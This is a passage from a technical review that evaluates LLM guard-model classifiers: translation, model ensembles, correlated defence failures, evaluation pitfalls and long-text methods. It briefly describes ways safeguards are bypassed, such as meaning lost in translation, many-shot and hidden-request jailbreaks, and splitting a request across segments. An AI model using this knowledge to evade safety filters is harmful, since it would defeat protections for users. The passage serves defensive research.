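| Model | Language | Original text | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Romanian | 17.9% | 50.5% |
| Llama | Greek | 24.7% | 64.2% |
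| Qwen | Romanian | 34.2% | 42.6% |
| Qwen | Greek | 46.8% | 51.1% |

Llama gained over 30 points in both languages but still fell well short of the 80% it reached on text originally in English. The study attributes part of the remaining gap to context lost in translation. Qwen, which did better on the original texts, gained only 4 to 8 points.

Lost meaning is a particular problem for safety, because a translation can be mostly accurate and still soften the harmful part. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) translated 296 harmful requests from English into several languages. In an audit of four languages, harmful intent survived in 94% to 100% of the translations. But only 202 of the 296 Igbo translations passed a stricter check that required three models to accept each one. An operator would be translating into English, so the loss may differ.

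*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that the risk is higher for dialects and mixed-language text, and that translation can introduce toxic content as well as hide it. Even a perfect translation may not be enough. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) gives the example of a request for someone's US Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries.

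Guard models that do worse in the original language can gain more from translating inputs before classification. Qwen3Guard's loose mode has a lot to gain, because it scores 31 points lower on toxic prompts in less common languages than on English ones. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found much smaller losses when they translated only the user's request to an agent into other languages. The largest significant drop in recall was 7.4 points, for a 9-billion-parameter model on requests in Amharic. Several larger models instead raised more false alarms, by up to 5 points. They mention translation before classification as a possible remedy but did not test it.

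An operator can also score both the original and the translation and flag the text if either is unsafe. This can catch harmful content that the translation loses, but a false alarm on either version will also flag the text.

### Asking several guard models

Two guard models can catch more harmful texts than one, depending on how their verdicts are combined. The table assumes that each model has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 5%, and that their errors are independent.

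| Rule | Unsafe recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One guard model | 70% | 5% |
| Two, either flags | 91% | 9.75% |
| Two, both must flag | 49% | 0.25% |
| Three, at least two flag | 78% | 0.7% |

Under the "either flags" rule, a harmful text gets through only if both models miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. The false alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%, just as it rises across segments.

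A fair comparison would also include a single guard model with its threshold lowered until its false positive rate reaches 9.75%. If that raised its recall to 85%, the second model would add 6 points of recall, not 21.

Shared errors shrink the gain further. If the two models miss harmful texts at rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, both miss a text with probability

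$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

With both miss rates at 30% and a correlation of 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.09 + 0.105, or 19.5%, so recall is 80.5% instead of the 91% expected if errors were independent. If false alarms are equally correlated, the false positive rate is 7.4% instead of 9.75%.

General language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. Several guard models, including Llama Guard 3 and both NemotronGuard models, share a base model, so their errors may well overlap too. Using another type of model does not guarantee different errors, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialised scoring models.

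A vote among several models is often no more accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting didn't reliably pick out the correct answer. Wind and colleagues tested four groups of three models on radiology questions, and the groups were on average slightly less accurate than their best members. When the models answered without documents, all three in a group chose the same wrong answer on about 6% of the questions.

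These studies used questions with several wrong answers, whereas two guard models that are both wrong about a text always give the same wrong label, so the relevant measure is how often they fail on the same texts. There is some direct evidence that adding guard models can hurt. On Kang and Li's TwinSafety dataset, taking the maximum of several guard models' scores did worse than using one of those models alone.

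### Measuring whether defences fail together

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether seven defences around Vicuna 7B fail together. The defences are a guard model, two filters that look for unusual text, two classifiers that read the chat model's hidden states, a system prompt that encourages refusals and the vote over altered prompts. Because only one is a guard model, the results don't show how much the failures of two guard models overlap, but the same method could be used to measure this.

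They first attacked each defence separately with 100 harmful requests and recorded which requests succeeded. Success correlated at 0.49 to 0.65 between pairs of defences that did not include the guard model. Most of this correlation comes from the requests themselves, so it is not strong evidence that the defences share weaknesses. Two runs of the same attack against the chat model with no defence correlated at 0.62 on average, and no pair exceeded this by more than 0.026, which is well within the measurement error. After adjusting for how often each request succeeded without any defence, the average correlation between pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

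Attacking each defence separately shows whether two defences are vulnerable to the same requests, but the attacker uses a different prompt against each. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also ran the same 800 attack prompts through every defence. The guard model blocked 786 of them. Two other defences blocked none, so their failures correlated perfectly. Both had passed on the chat model's own answer, so this correlation doesn't reveal a shared weakness. Comparing each defence's results with the undefended chat model's on the same prompts exposes such cases.

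Finally, they attacked combinations of defences directly. The table compares the share of attacks that succeeded with the share predicted from the separate tests. The prediction counts a request as successful only if it got past every defence in the combination in those tests.

| Defences | Predicted | Measured | Strongest defence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
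| Both hidden-state classifiers | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| One text filter and the vote over altered prompts | 59% | 66% | 65% |

Wherever the difference was large enough to measure, the combination did worse than predicted. None of the four pairs tested beat its stronger member. Combining the six weaker defences helped, but the guard model alone was far better than all six together. The guard model was less effective against a second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, and 19% of those attempts succeeded.

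Adding defences also blocked far more harmless prompts. With the guard model alone, 26% of 100 harmless prompts got no answer. With all seven defences, 83% got none, including 23 prompts that every defence had allowed when tested separately. In another set of 400 harmless prompts, only two got an answer with all seven defences in place.

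## How to test whether a method helps

A method can raise a guard model's recall or F1 on a benchmark without making it any better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones. A sound comparison has six parts, and leaving one out can lead to a false conclusion:

| Requirement | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| The same guard model and prompt format, with and without the method | The method helped, when a better model or prompt did |
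| A baseline with its threshold moved to the same false positive rate | The method detects more harm, when it only flags more texts |
| A baseline with the same amount of computation | The idea behind the method works, when any extra calls would have helped |
| Settings chosen on separate data | The settings will work on new texts, when they only fit the test |
| Several guard models | The method works in general, when it fixes one model's quirk |
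| Uncertainty intervals | A small difference is real, when it is chance |

Prompt format alone can change a classifier's accuracy. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, gave five guard models the same 1,445 prompts in seven formats. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard 8B's varied by only about a point. A researcher who changed the format while adding a method could mistake a 20-point gain from the format for an effect of the method.

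### Matching the false positive rate

To test whether a method does more than flag more texts, a researcher can lower the unmodified guard model's threshold until its false positive rate matches the method's, then compare recall. Chen and colleagues did not include this comparison. On SafetyNIAH, chunked detection with routing raised the false positive rate by about 12 points, and their averages imply that recall on unsafe texts rose from roughly 54% to 84%. Lowering the threshold might have produced some of that 30-point gain.

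The researcher should set the threshold on separate data and report the false positive rate on the test set, because it can differ from the target rate. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies small classifiers that read a model's hidden states and keep their old threshold when the model changes. It divides the measured false positive rate by the target, and counts a classifier as damaged if an update at least doubles its false positives or cuts them by at least half.

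If a method raises recall and lowers the false positive rate, moving a threshold can't explain the result. Zhang and Wan report both improvements for RST-Guarder.

### Recall at a strict limit

Operators who can accept very few false alarms need to know recall at a low false positive rate, which accuracy and F1 can hide. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B as a guard model and ran it with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning tended to raise accuracy across the models they tested. But with the threshold set to flag at most 1% of safe texts, the Llama model caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without. Reasoning pushed its scores toward 0 or 1 even when the verdict was wrong, so a higher threshold couldn't filter out the mistakes.

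*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) reports a similar gap between LeanGuard, a guard model with 395 million parameters that gives a score without reasoning, and GuardReasoner 1B, a reasoning model three times its size. Their average F1 scores were almost the same, at 82.9 for LeanGuard and 82.1 for GuardReasoner 1B. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of unsafe texts and GuardReasoner 1B caught 10.1%. The two models also differ in architecture, so Chegini and colleagues' comparison is better evidence of what causes the gap.

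Measuring recall at a false-alarm limit of 1% requires many safe texts. With only 300, the limit allows three false alarms, so the scores of a few odd texts determine the threshold.

### Are current benchmarks hard enough?

Na also trained the same small Llama model in two ways on 127,465 conversations, either to write out its reasoning or to give only the verdict. Average F1 over three training runs was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. Na suggests that either guard models don't need reasoning or the benchmarks are too easy to show its benefit.

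Other results in the study support the second explanation. LeanGuard matched GuardReasoner 1B when it read at most 512 tokens of each text, because most benchmark texts are short or have their harmful content near the start. Deliberately corrupting 30% of LeanGuard's training labels lowered its F1 by only 2.5 points.

A benchmark can't show whether a method helps with long texts if 512 tokens are enough to do well on it. It may still be hard in other ways, since LeanGuard misses more than half of the unsafe texts at a 1% false positive rate. Measuring recall at a low false positive rate can reveal differences between guard models that F1 no longer shows.

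### Matching the computation

Chunked detection with routing processes 2.9 times as many tokens as a single call on SafetyNIAH's longest texts. An operator could use the same computation to run a second guard model or to score reworded versions of the text, so a fair test would include one of these as a baseline. Chen and colleagues compare their two methods only with each other and with the unmodified guard model.

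The most informative baseline keeps everything except the idea under test. For RST-Guarder, that would mean scoring the same segments and taking the maximum score instead of using the discourse tree. Kang and Li similarly compared R2-Guard's rules with the maximum of the same guard models' scores. For attention-head sharpening, a researcher could sharpen the same number of randomly chosen heads at the same temperature.

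### Choosing settings on separate data

Chen and colleagues chose their settings on 70% of SafetyNIAH and tested them on the rest. Each passage appears in two texts, one with random filler and one with related filler. They kept both texts in the same part so that the settings weren't tested on passages used to choose them. Average F1 for chunked detection was 82.4 on the part used to choose settings and 82.0 on the test part, so the settings barely overfitted.

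An automated search without separate data is riskier. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tested 48 settings for a safety system around the chat model Mistral 7B, covering every combination of four optional safety instructions and three filter modes (off, mild and strict). The study ran each setting on the same 50 malware prompts, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts, and held back no other prompts to check the best setting.

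With 50 prompts, a measured attack success rate of around 45% has a standard error of about 7 points. If all 48 settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would still look about 15 points better than the average. Reusing the same prompts makes the errors less independent, so luck probably accounts for a smaller gap than that, but the results show signs of noise. For example, the mild filter replaces responses with a harm score of at least 0.5, while the strict one replaces only those with at least 0.8, so the strict filter should let more through despite its name. Yet without safety instructions, 44% of malware prompts succeeded under the mild filter and 38% under the strict one, a difference of three prompts.

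A more serious problem is that the classifier that filters responses also scores whether an attack succeeded, which Abdulkadir acknowledges as a source of bias. The mild filter replaces every response scored 0.5 or higher with a refusal, but the classifier still labelled 90% of jailbreaks as successful when the system used this filter alone. Unless the threshold for success was below 0.5, the classifier must have labelled refusals as harmful. The search would then have favoured settings that score well because of the classifier's mistakes.

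Abdulkadir also ran a faster search, which tried 24 settings on only 10 prompts per set and retested the best five on all 50. It found settings about as good as those from the full search. Because both searches used the same prompts, their agreement doesn't show that the settings would work on new prompts.

*MAS-Guard* (2026) describes a safer way to automate the search. An AI agent rewrites a guard model's prompt to maximise the average of unsafe and safe recall while keeping the false positive rate at or below 1%. The agent can't change the evaluation code, and its development data doesn't overlap with the test benchmarks.

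### How certain a difference is

Young calculated uncertainty intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing prompts at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculating the score thousands of times. The 95% margin of error is about 2.6 points with 1,445 prompts and 8.2 points with 145.

When two versions judge the same texts, a paired test is more sensitive than comparing their intervals. McNemar's test uses only the texts on which one version is right and the other wrong. If the method corrects $b$ verdicts and spoils $c$, the test statistic is

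$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Suppose a method corrects 30 of 1,000 verdicts and makes 12 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rises by 1.8 points, well within the margin of error for each version alone, but $\chi^2$ is 7.7, and chance would produce a difference this large in only about one in 180 tests. That would be convincing if this were the only planned comparison. Young made 45 comparisons and therefore required a probability below 0.0011, which this example would not meet.

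Texts that share a source give less information than the same number of independent texts. Chen and colleagues' two attack sets have 320 and 960 texts, but both are built from the same 80 harmful requests. For a recall of 80%, the margin of error would be about 2.5 points with 960 independent texts but almost 9 points with 80. The true margin for the larger set lies between these, depending on how similar the results are for texts built from the same request. Estimating the margin by resampling whole requests instead of single texts would account for this similarity.

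Intervals based on texts also ignore differences between guard models. On SafetyNIAH, the interval for the average F1 with chunked detection is 81.4 to 82.6. But the gain from chunked detection across all five test sets ranges from about zero for one guard model to 40 points for another. If the six models were a random sample of guard models, the 95% interval for the average gain of 21.8 points would run from about 3 to 40. An operator with a seventh guard model can't assume the gain will be close to the average.

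### Test sets made only of attacks

A guard model that flags every text has 100% recall on a test set made only of attacks. A rise in recall on such a set can therefore come from better detection, flagging more texts of every kind, or both.

Two of Chen and colleagues' five test sets, MSJ and NINJA, contain only attacks. MSJ uses many-shot jailbreaking, which puts a long series of harmful example exchanges before the actual request. NINJA hides a harmful request in harmless text written by a language model. Chunked detection raised average recall from 73.6% to 100% on MSJ and from 65.0% to 81.3% on NINJA.

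Chunked detection gets a perfect score on MSJ, whose texts average 26,000 words. But it also wrongly flags at least a third of the longest harmless SafetyNIAH texts, so it would probably have flagged many of the MSJ texts even if they had contained nothing harmful. Testing it on a matching set of long, harmless conversations with many example exchanges would show how many.

The other three sets also contain safe texts. The table compares the average F1 of the six guard models with the F1 from flagging every text, which can be calculated from the share of unsafe texts. Qwen3G-long and RShield-long are model responses with added filler.

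| Test set | Unsafe share | Flagging everything | Unmodified | Chunked detection | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyNIAH | 58% | 73.3 | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3G-long | 54% | 69.9 | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 |
| RShield-long | 34% | 50.4 | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |

The unmodified guard models do worse than flagging everything on two of the three sets, so a large rise in F1 is not hard to achieve there. Sharpening beats flagging everything by only 1.5 points on Qwen3G-long. The best evidence for chunked detection comes from RShield-long, where F1 rose by 22 points and the false positive rate fell from 24.9% to 23.7%.

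Chunked detection's average gain is 22.1 points on the three mixed sets and 21.8 points when the two attack sets are included. The attack sets therefore didn't inflate the average, but they add little evidence.

### When harmful texts are rare

Even a mixed test set usually contains far more harm than real traffic. If a share $\pi$ of texts is unsafe, and a guard model has recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$, its precision is

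$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

The table shows the results for 100,000 texts with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%.

| Unsafe share | Unsafe texts caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 66.7% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

In the last row, only about one in 56 flagged texts is harmful. For half of them to be harmful, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.09%.

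A method can also look better on a balanced test set but do worse in traffic where harmful texts are rare. Suppose a method raises recall from 90% to 95% and the false positive rate from 5% to 10%. On a balanced test set, F1 rises from 92.3 to 92.7. In traffic with one harmful text in a thousand, the method catches five more harmful texts per 100,000 texts but adds 4,995 false alarms, about 1,000 for each additional harmful text caught.

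This effect is well known in medicine. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) describes a competition to detect early signs of cancer in images of the oesophagus. On a test set with a realistic share of cases, precision at high recall stayed below 4% for every team.

An operator can estimate false alarms from ordinary traffic without labelling it, because nearly all of that traffic is harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's trained defences against jailbreaks raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, so even a sample of this size gives only a rough estimate.

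### Counting unreadable answers

On SafetyNIAH texts of 32,768 words, 39.7% of WildGuard's answers and 36.0% of NemotronGuard V3's were unreadable. Chen and colleagues count each unreadable answer as an error, either a miss on an unsafe text or a false alarm on a safe one.

Other ways of counting give very different results. There are 2,200 unsafe and 1,600 safe texts at this length. WildGuard correctly flagged only two of the unsafe texts, so it probably flagged almost none of the safe ones. In that case, its 689 errors on safe texts were all unreadable answers, and the remaining 820 unreadable answers were on unsafe texts. Under that assumption, its results would be:

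| How unreadable answers count | Unsafe recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| As errors | 0.1% | 43% |
| As "safe" | 0.1% | 0% |
| As "unsafe" | 37% | 43% |
| Not at all | 0.1% | 0% |

The first row suggests that WildGuard flags many harmless texts, when it actually flags almost nothing. Excluding unreadable answers hides the problem completely. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) defines its metrics over "valid evaluation records", which would also hide the problem if records with unreadable answers don't count as valid.

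The choice of how to score unreadable answers can also create most of a method's apparent gain. On MSJ, the guard model YuFeng-XGuard had a recall of 10.6% because 88.1% of its answers were unreadable, and chunked detection raised its recall to 100%. An operator who blocks every text without a readable verdict would have caught 98.7% of these attacks without chunked detection. Counting those unreadable answers as blocks is enough to lower the average gain on MSJ from 26 points to 12.

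When the classifier gives an unreadable answer, a test should count the text as blocked or passed, depending on what the operator's system would do with it, and report the share of such answers separately. Restoring readable answers is a benefit, but an operator may be able to get it more easily by reading the harm score from the label tokens.

### Disputed labels

People often disagree about whether a text is harmful. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabeled prompts from WildGuardMix and agreed with the original labels on 72.5% of them. They judged another 15.2% harmful although the dataset labels them safe, and the reverse was true for 12.3%. Language models disagree too. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the texts from BeaverTails, a set of model responses.

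Random label errors make a real improvement look smaller. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, a true accuracy gain of $d$ appears as $(1-2e)d$, so a 5-point gain looks like 4 points when 10% of labels are wrong. Errors in one direction are more misleading. If many harmless texts in a dataset are labeled unsafe, a method that flags more texts will look better than it is.

*HaloGuard 1.0* reports that its developers reviewed 1,420 of their guard models' failures and attributed 77% of the misses to wrong labels, but most of the false alarms to the models. They were judging their own models, so an independent review might attribute a smaller share of the misses to wrong labels.

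Recall at a strict false positive rate is especially sensitive to label errors. Suppose 2% of the texts labelled safe are really harmful, and a guard model scores every harmful text above every harmless one. To keep the measured false positive rate at 1%, the threshold has to be above the scores of half the mislabelled texts. If their scores are typical of harmful texts, recall drops to 50% even though the model's ranking is perfect. Label errors may partly explain the low recall figures for LeanGuard and other guard models.

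### Benchmarks that guard models may have seen

A guard model may do well on a public benchmark because its training data contained the same or similar texts. Young compared accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public datasets with accuracy on 145 newly written ones:

| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
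| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |

Overlap with training data could explain part of these drops, but Young notes that the study can't prove it. The new prompts are also harder, because Young disguised most of them as business or research requests. Some labels are debatable. In one example, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get access to the vendor database, and a guard model could reasonably allow that request. Finally, 93% of the new prompts are harmful, compared with about 62% of the public ones, and this difference alone lowers the accuracy of a guard model that flags few prompts.

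SafetyNIAH's passages come from 17 public benchmarks, which may overlap with a guard model's training data. Overlap affects the model's results both with and without a training-free method, but it might still exaggerate the method's gain. If the model detects a passage from its training data only when little else surrounds it, splitting the text will help more than it would with a new passage. Testing with newly written passages would show whether this happens.

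### Natural long texts

Qwen3G-long and RShield-long are less independent of SafetyNIAH than they look, because Chen and colleagues lengthened the responses in both with Wikipedia text. In their tests with other filler, chunked detection raised average F1 from 47.0 to 71.0 in chat logs, from 67.9 to 80.0 in code and from 57.4 to 74.1 in Chinese text. About half of the passages in these tests are unsafe, so flagging everything would give an F1 of about 67. The gains don't depend on English Wikipedia filler, but the harmful part in these tests is still an inserted passage.

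An operator can do a more natural test on real traffic without labelling all of it. They run the guard model with and without the method on the same long texts and label only those on which the verdicts differ. If the method flags 300 additional texts and 12 of them are harmful, it adds 24 false alarms for each additional harmful text it catches. This test doesn't measure overall recall, because texts that both versions miss stay unlabelled.

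### Attackers who know the method

Fixed test sets can't show how well a method works once attackers adapt to it. Many-shot jailbreaking and NINJA target a chat model's own safety training, not chunked detection. An attacker who knew that an operator splits texts into segments could spread a request over several of them.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four trained defence systems by letting people attack them. Because the number of attempts differed between systems, it reports serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries. It also gives refusal rates from each system's first week in real use, so a system can't look good simply by refusing more.

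A test of a training-free method could follow the same plan. The attackers would know how the method works and get the same number of attempts against the guard model with and without it. The number of attempts matters even if none succeeds, because after 300 independent failures the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. Attackers who learn from each failure may do better than that.

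## Which guard models gain, under what conditions and at what cost

Two of the six guard models that Chen and colleagues tested gained 40 points from chunked detection, and two others gained almost nothing. The difference seems to come mainly from how early each model starts to miss harm as texts get longer, but false alarms and unreadable answers also contribute.

### How LongGuard chooses a setting

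The best segment length or attention temperature depends on the guard model and the text, so Chen and colleagues look it up in their table of fitted settings, with one entry for each text length and type (prompt or response).

The candidates for each entry are the four segment lengths for chunked detection, and 12 combinations of temperature and share of heads for attention-head sharpening. "Do nothing" is also a candidate for both methods, and is chosen if no setting raises unsafe F1 on the synthetic texts.

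When a new text arrives, the system takes these steps:

1. It runs the unmodified guard model on the whole text and stops if the verdict is "unsafe".
2. It finds the table entry for the text's length and type.
3. If the entry is "do nothing", it returns the first verdict.
4. Otherwise, it runs the guard model again with the setting from the table and returns the new verdict.

Suppose a guard model judges a 4,000-word response safe, and the table gives a segment length of 256 words. The system then splits the response into 16 segments, checks each one, and flags the response if any segment is unsafe.

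Because of the first step, routing can add flags but never remove them, so it preserves both the guard model's correct detections and its false alarms. PolyGuard, for example, wrongly flags 33% of safe texts at 256 words, and no table entry can lower that rate. RST-Guarder replaces the verdict on the whole text with a combination of segment scores, so it can clear a text that the guard model would have flagged. It can therefore reduce false positives, as Zhang and Wan report, but it can also remove correct flags.

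The table improves only slightly on one fixed setting for chunked detection. Choosing the setting by text length adds 0.5 points, distinguishing prompts from responses adds 0.8, and keeping every first flag adds 0.1. An operator without labelled texts could pick a segment length and probably get most of the gain in F1, but the false positive rate depends heavily on the length chosen.

### Gains for each guard model

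The table shows each guard model's average score on Chen and colleagues' five test sets and how many points each method adds with routing. The score is unsafe F1 on three sets and unsafe recall on the two that contain only attacks. The last two columns come from Chen and colleagues' tests of the unmodified models on SafetyNIAH.

| Guard model | Unmodified | Chunked detection | Sharpening | Unsafe recall at 4,096 words | False positive rate at 256 words |
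|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NemotronGuard V3 8B | 42.7 | +40.0 | +26.8 | 37% | 14% |
| NemotronGuard V2 8B | 39.1 | +40.0 | +28.1 | 17% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 55.9 | +26.4 | +11.5 | 26% | 8% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 63.4 | +22.7 | +6.2 | 70% | 11% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 87.2 | +1.8 | +1.6 | 80% | 15% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 82.3 | −0.1 | +1.3 | 87% | 33% |

Some of the gains are small because the method left the responses unsplit. With chunked detection, Qwen3Guard's F1 on both sets of long responses matches its original F1 to two decimal places. The table's entry for responses of those lengths was almost certainly "do nothing", because splitting had not raised F1 on the synthetic texts.

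Chunked detection lowered PolyGuard's F1 on RShield-long, one of those response sets, from 78.1 to 75.9. Routing can't remove a flag, so the model caught at least as many unsafe texts as before, and the drop must come from more false alarms. PolyGuard has the highest false positive rate of the six on short texts, and splitting gives it many short texts to classify.

### Do weak guard models simply have more room to improve?

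The guard models with the lowest starting scores gained the most from chunked detection, and the correlation between starting score and gain is −0.99. This correlation is not very informative by itself, because gain is the final score minus the starting score. All six models ended between 79 and 89, so those that started lowest had to gain the most.

A better test is the share of its missing points that each model recovered. With chunked detection, Llama Guard 3 and the two NemotronGuard models recovered 60% to 70% of theirs, while Qwen3Guard recovered 14% of its missing 13 points and PolyGuard recovered none of its missing 18. Room for improvement therefore does not fully explain the differences in gains.

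The total loss of recall on long texts doesn't explain the difference either. NemotronGuard V2 gained far more than Qwen3Guard, although its unsafe recall fell by only 39 points between 256 and 32,768 words, compared with 54 for Qwen3Guard. The difference is that NemotronGuard V2's recall fell at shorter lengths. It had lost most of its recall by 4,096 words, while Qwen3Guard still caught 80% of unsafe texts at that length.

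Half of SafetyNIAH's texts are at most 2,048 words long, so a model that fails only on the longest texts could gain a lot on those but only a little on average. At 32,768 words, Qwen3Guard catches 33% of unsafe texts and PolyGuard 50%. If most of Qwen3Guard's 4.9-point gain on SafetyNIAH came from the two longest of the eight lengths, its gain there would be roughly 20 points. This is a guess, because Chen and colleagues report gains by length only as an average over the six models.

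The base model could also be responsible. The three guard models with early losses are all fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and the other three come from Qwen models. Six models are too few to separate the effect of the base model from that of early failure. But the base model doesn't fully determine when a guard model fails, since GuardReasoner 8B, also made from Llama 3.1 8B, still catches 63% of unsafe texts at 4,096 words.

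The operating mode also matters. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on Qwen3Guard's strict mode. In loose mode, the same model catches only 39% of unsafe texts at 4,096 words, so it might gain much more from splitting. But an operator using loose mode should first try switching to strict mode, which raises recall to 80% without extra calls and raises the false positive rate from 4% to 14%.

Splitting long texts may not help a guard model that also does badly on short ones. ShieldGemma 9B catches only 41% of unsafe texts even at 256 words, so it would probably miss many unsafe 256-word segments too. The six models tested with splitting all caught at least 64% at that length, so the results don't show how splitting would affect a weaker model.

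### Gains from unreadable answers

YuFeng-XGuard's gain of 22.7 points comes mostly from one test set:

| Test set | Unmodified | Chunked detection | Change | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSJ (many-shot attacks) | 10.6 | 100.0 | +89.4 | 17.9 |
| SafetyNIAH | 75.9 | 84.4 | +8.5 | 1.7 |
| NINJA (hidden requests) | 72.7 | 78.4 | +5.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3G-long | 74.0 | 83.8 | +9.9 | 2.0 |
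| RShield-long | 83.7 | 83.6 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Most of the unmodified model's answers on MSJ were unreadable. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the example exchanges in each attack rather than to a failure of detection. The gain on the other four sets averages 6.0 points. If the operator blocks texts without a readable verdict, the gain on MSJ falls to 1.3 points and the average gain over all five sets falls to 5.1.

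Most of YuFeng-XGuard's gain from sharpening also comes from MSJ. Recall on that set rose from 10.6% to 31.6%, which accounts for 4.2 points of the 6.2-point average gain. The gain on the other four sets averages 2.5 points.

Unreadable answers probably inflate the gains of NemotronGuard V3 as well. At 32,768 words, 36% of its answers on SafetyNIAH (about 1,370 of 3,800) were unreadable because they weren't in the required format. Even if all of its roughly 735 errors on safe texts were unreadable answers, at least 630 of its roughly 1,830 misses on unsafe texts, or about a third, must have been unreadable too.

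### Chat logs, code and Chinese text

The methods also help when the filler isn't English Wikipedia. These are Chen and colleagues' results for the other three kinds of filler, averaged over the six guard models:

| Filler | Unsafe recall at 256 words | At 2,048 | At 32,768 | Unmodified F1 | Chunked detection | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 68.7% | 44.0% | 27.3% | 47.0 | +24.0 | +12.0 |
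| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 51.0% | 38.7% | 57.4 | +16.7 | +10.5 |
| Code | 83.7% | 66.0% | 49.0% | 67.9 | +12.1 | +8.6 |

Both methods helped most in chat logs, where the unmodified models did worst. The settings came from tables fitted on English Wikipedia filler, so an operator may not need a new table for each kind of text.

But only the filler is new in this test. The passages come from the same pool as those used to fit the tables, so the Chinese texts don't include a new set of harmful Chinese passages. Each recall figure is also based on only about 50 unsafe passages per length. Chen and colleagues don't give false positive rates for these texts or results for each guard model. They screened the Wikipedia text but don't describe screening the new filler. Real chat logs may contain harmful material, and if a guard model flagged it in a text labelled safe, that correct verdict would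 be counted as a false alarm.

### Which method suits which text length

Sharpening does better on short texts and chunked detection on long ones. The table shows average unsafe F1 on SafetyNIAH for the best single setting of each method at each length, without routing.

| Text length in words | Unmodified | Best chunked detection | Best sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 82.7 | 81.9 | 84.3 |
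| 512 | 80.7 | 81.0 | 83.1 |
| 1,024 | 73.8 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| 2,048 | 66.7 | 80.0 | 76.8 |
| 4,096 | 59.8 | 79.8 | 74.2 |
| 16,384 | 49.2 | 78.4 | 65.4 |
| 32,768 | 40.2 | 78.1 | 56.2 |

Splitting and sharpening score about the same at 1,024 words, but splitting is 22 points ahead at 32,768 words, probably because sharpening leaves all the filler in the input. At 16,384 words and above, sharpening scores below the 73.3 that a guard model would get by flagging every text.

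The comparison is slightly biased towards sharpening, because its best result is chosen from 12 settings and that of chunked detection from only four. The half-point gap at 1,024 words is therefore not meaningful.

### Calls, tokens and delay

Chunked detection needs many more calls than sharpening. If a guard model initially judges a 32,768-word text safe, checking it again in 256-word segments takes another 128 calls, while sharpening takes one more. Overlapping windows require even more calls. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes the stride, the distance between the starts of two windows, as a way to trade the number of calls against coverage. With 1,024-token windows, a 40,000-token text needs about 78 windows at a stride of 512 and 52 at a stride of 768. But the longer stride reduces the length of passage guaranteed to fit whole in one window from 512 tokens to 256.

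The number of tokens grows less than the number of calls. On SafetyNIAH, Chen and colleagues measured these costs with routing, relative to one call of the unmodified guard model:

| Text length in words | Chunked detection | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.44 | 1.48 |
| 1,024 | 1.97 | 1.55 |
| 4,096 | 2.86 | 1.65 |
| 16,384 | 2.88 | 1.74 |
| 32,768 | 2.94 | 1.76 |

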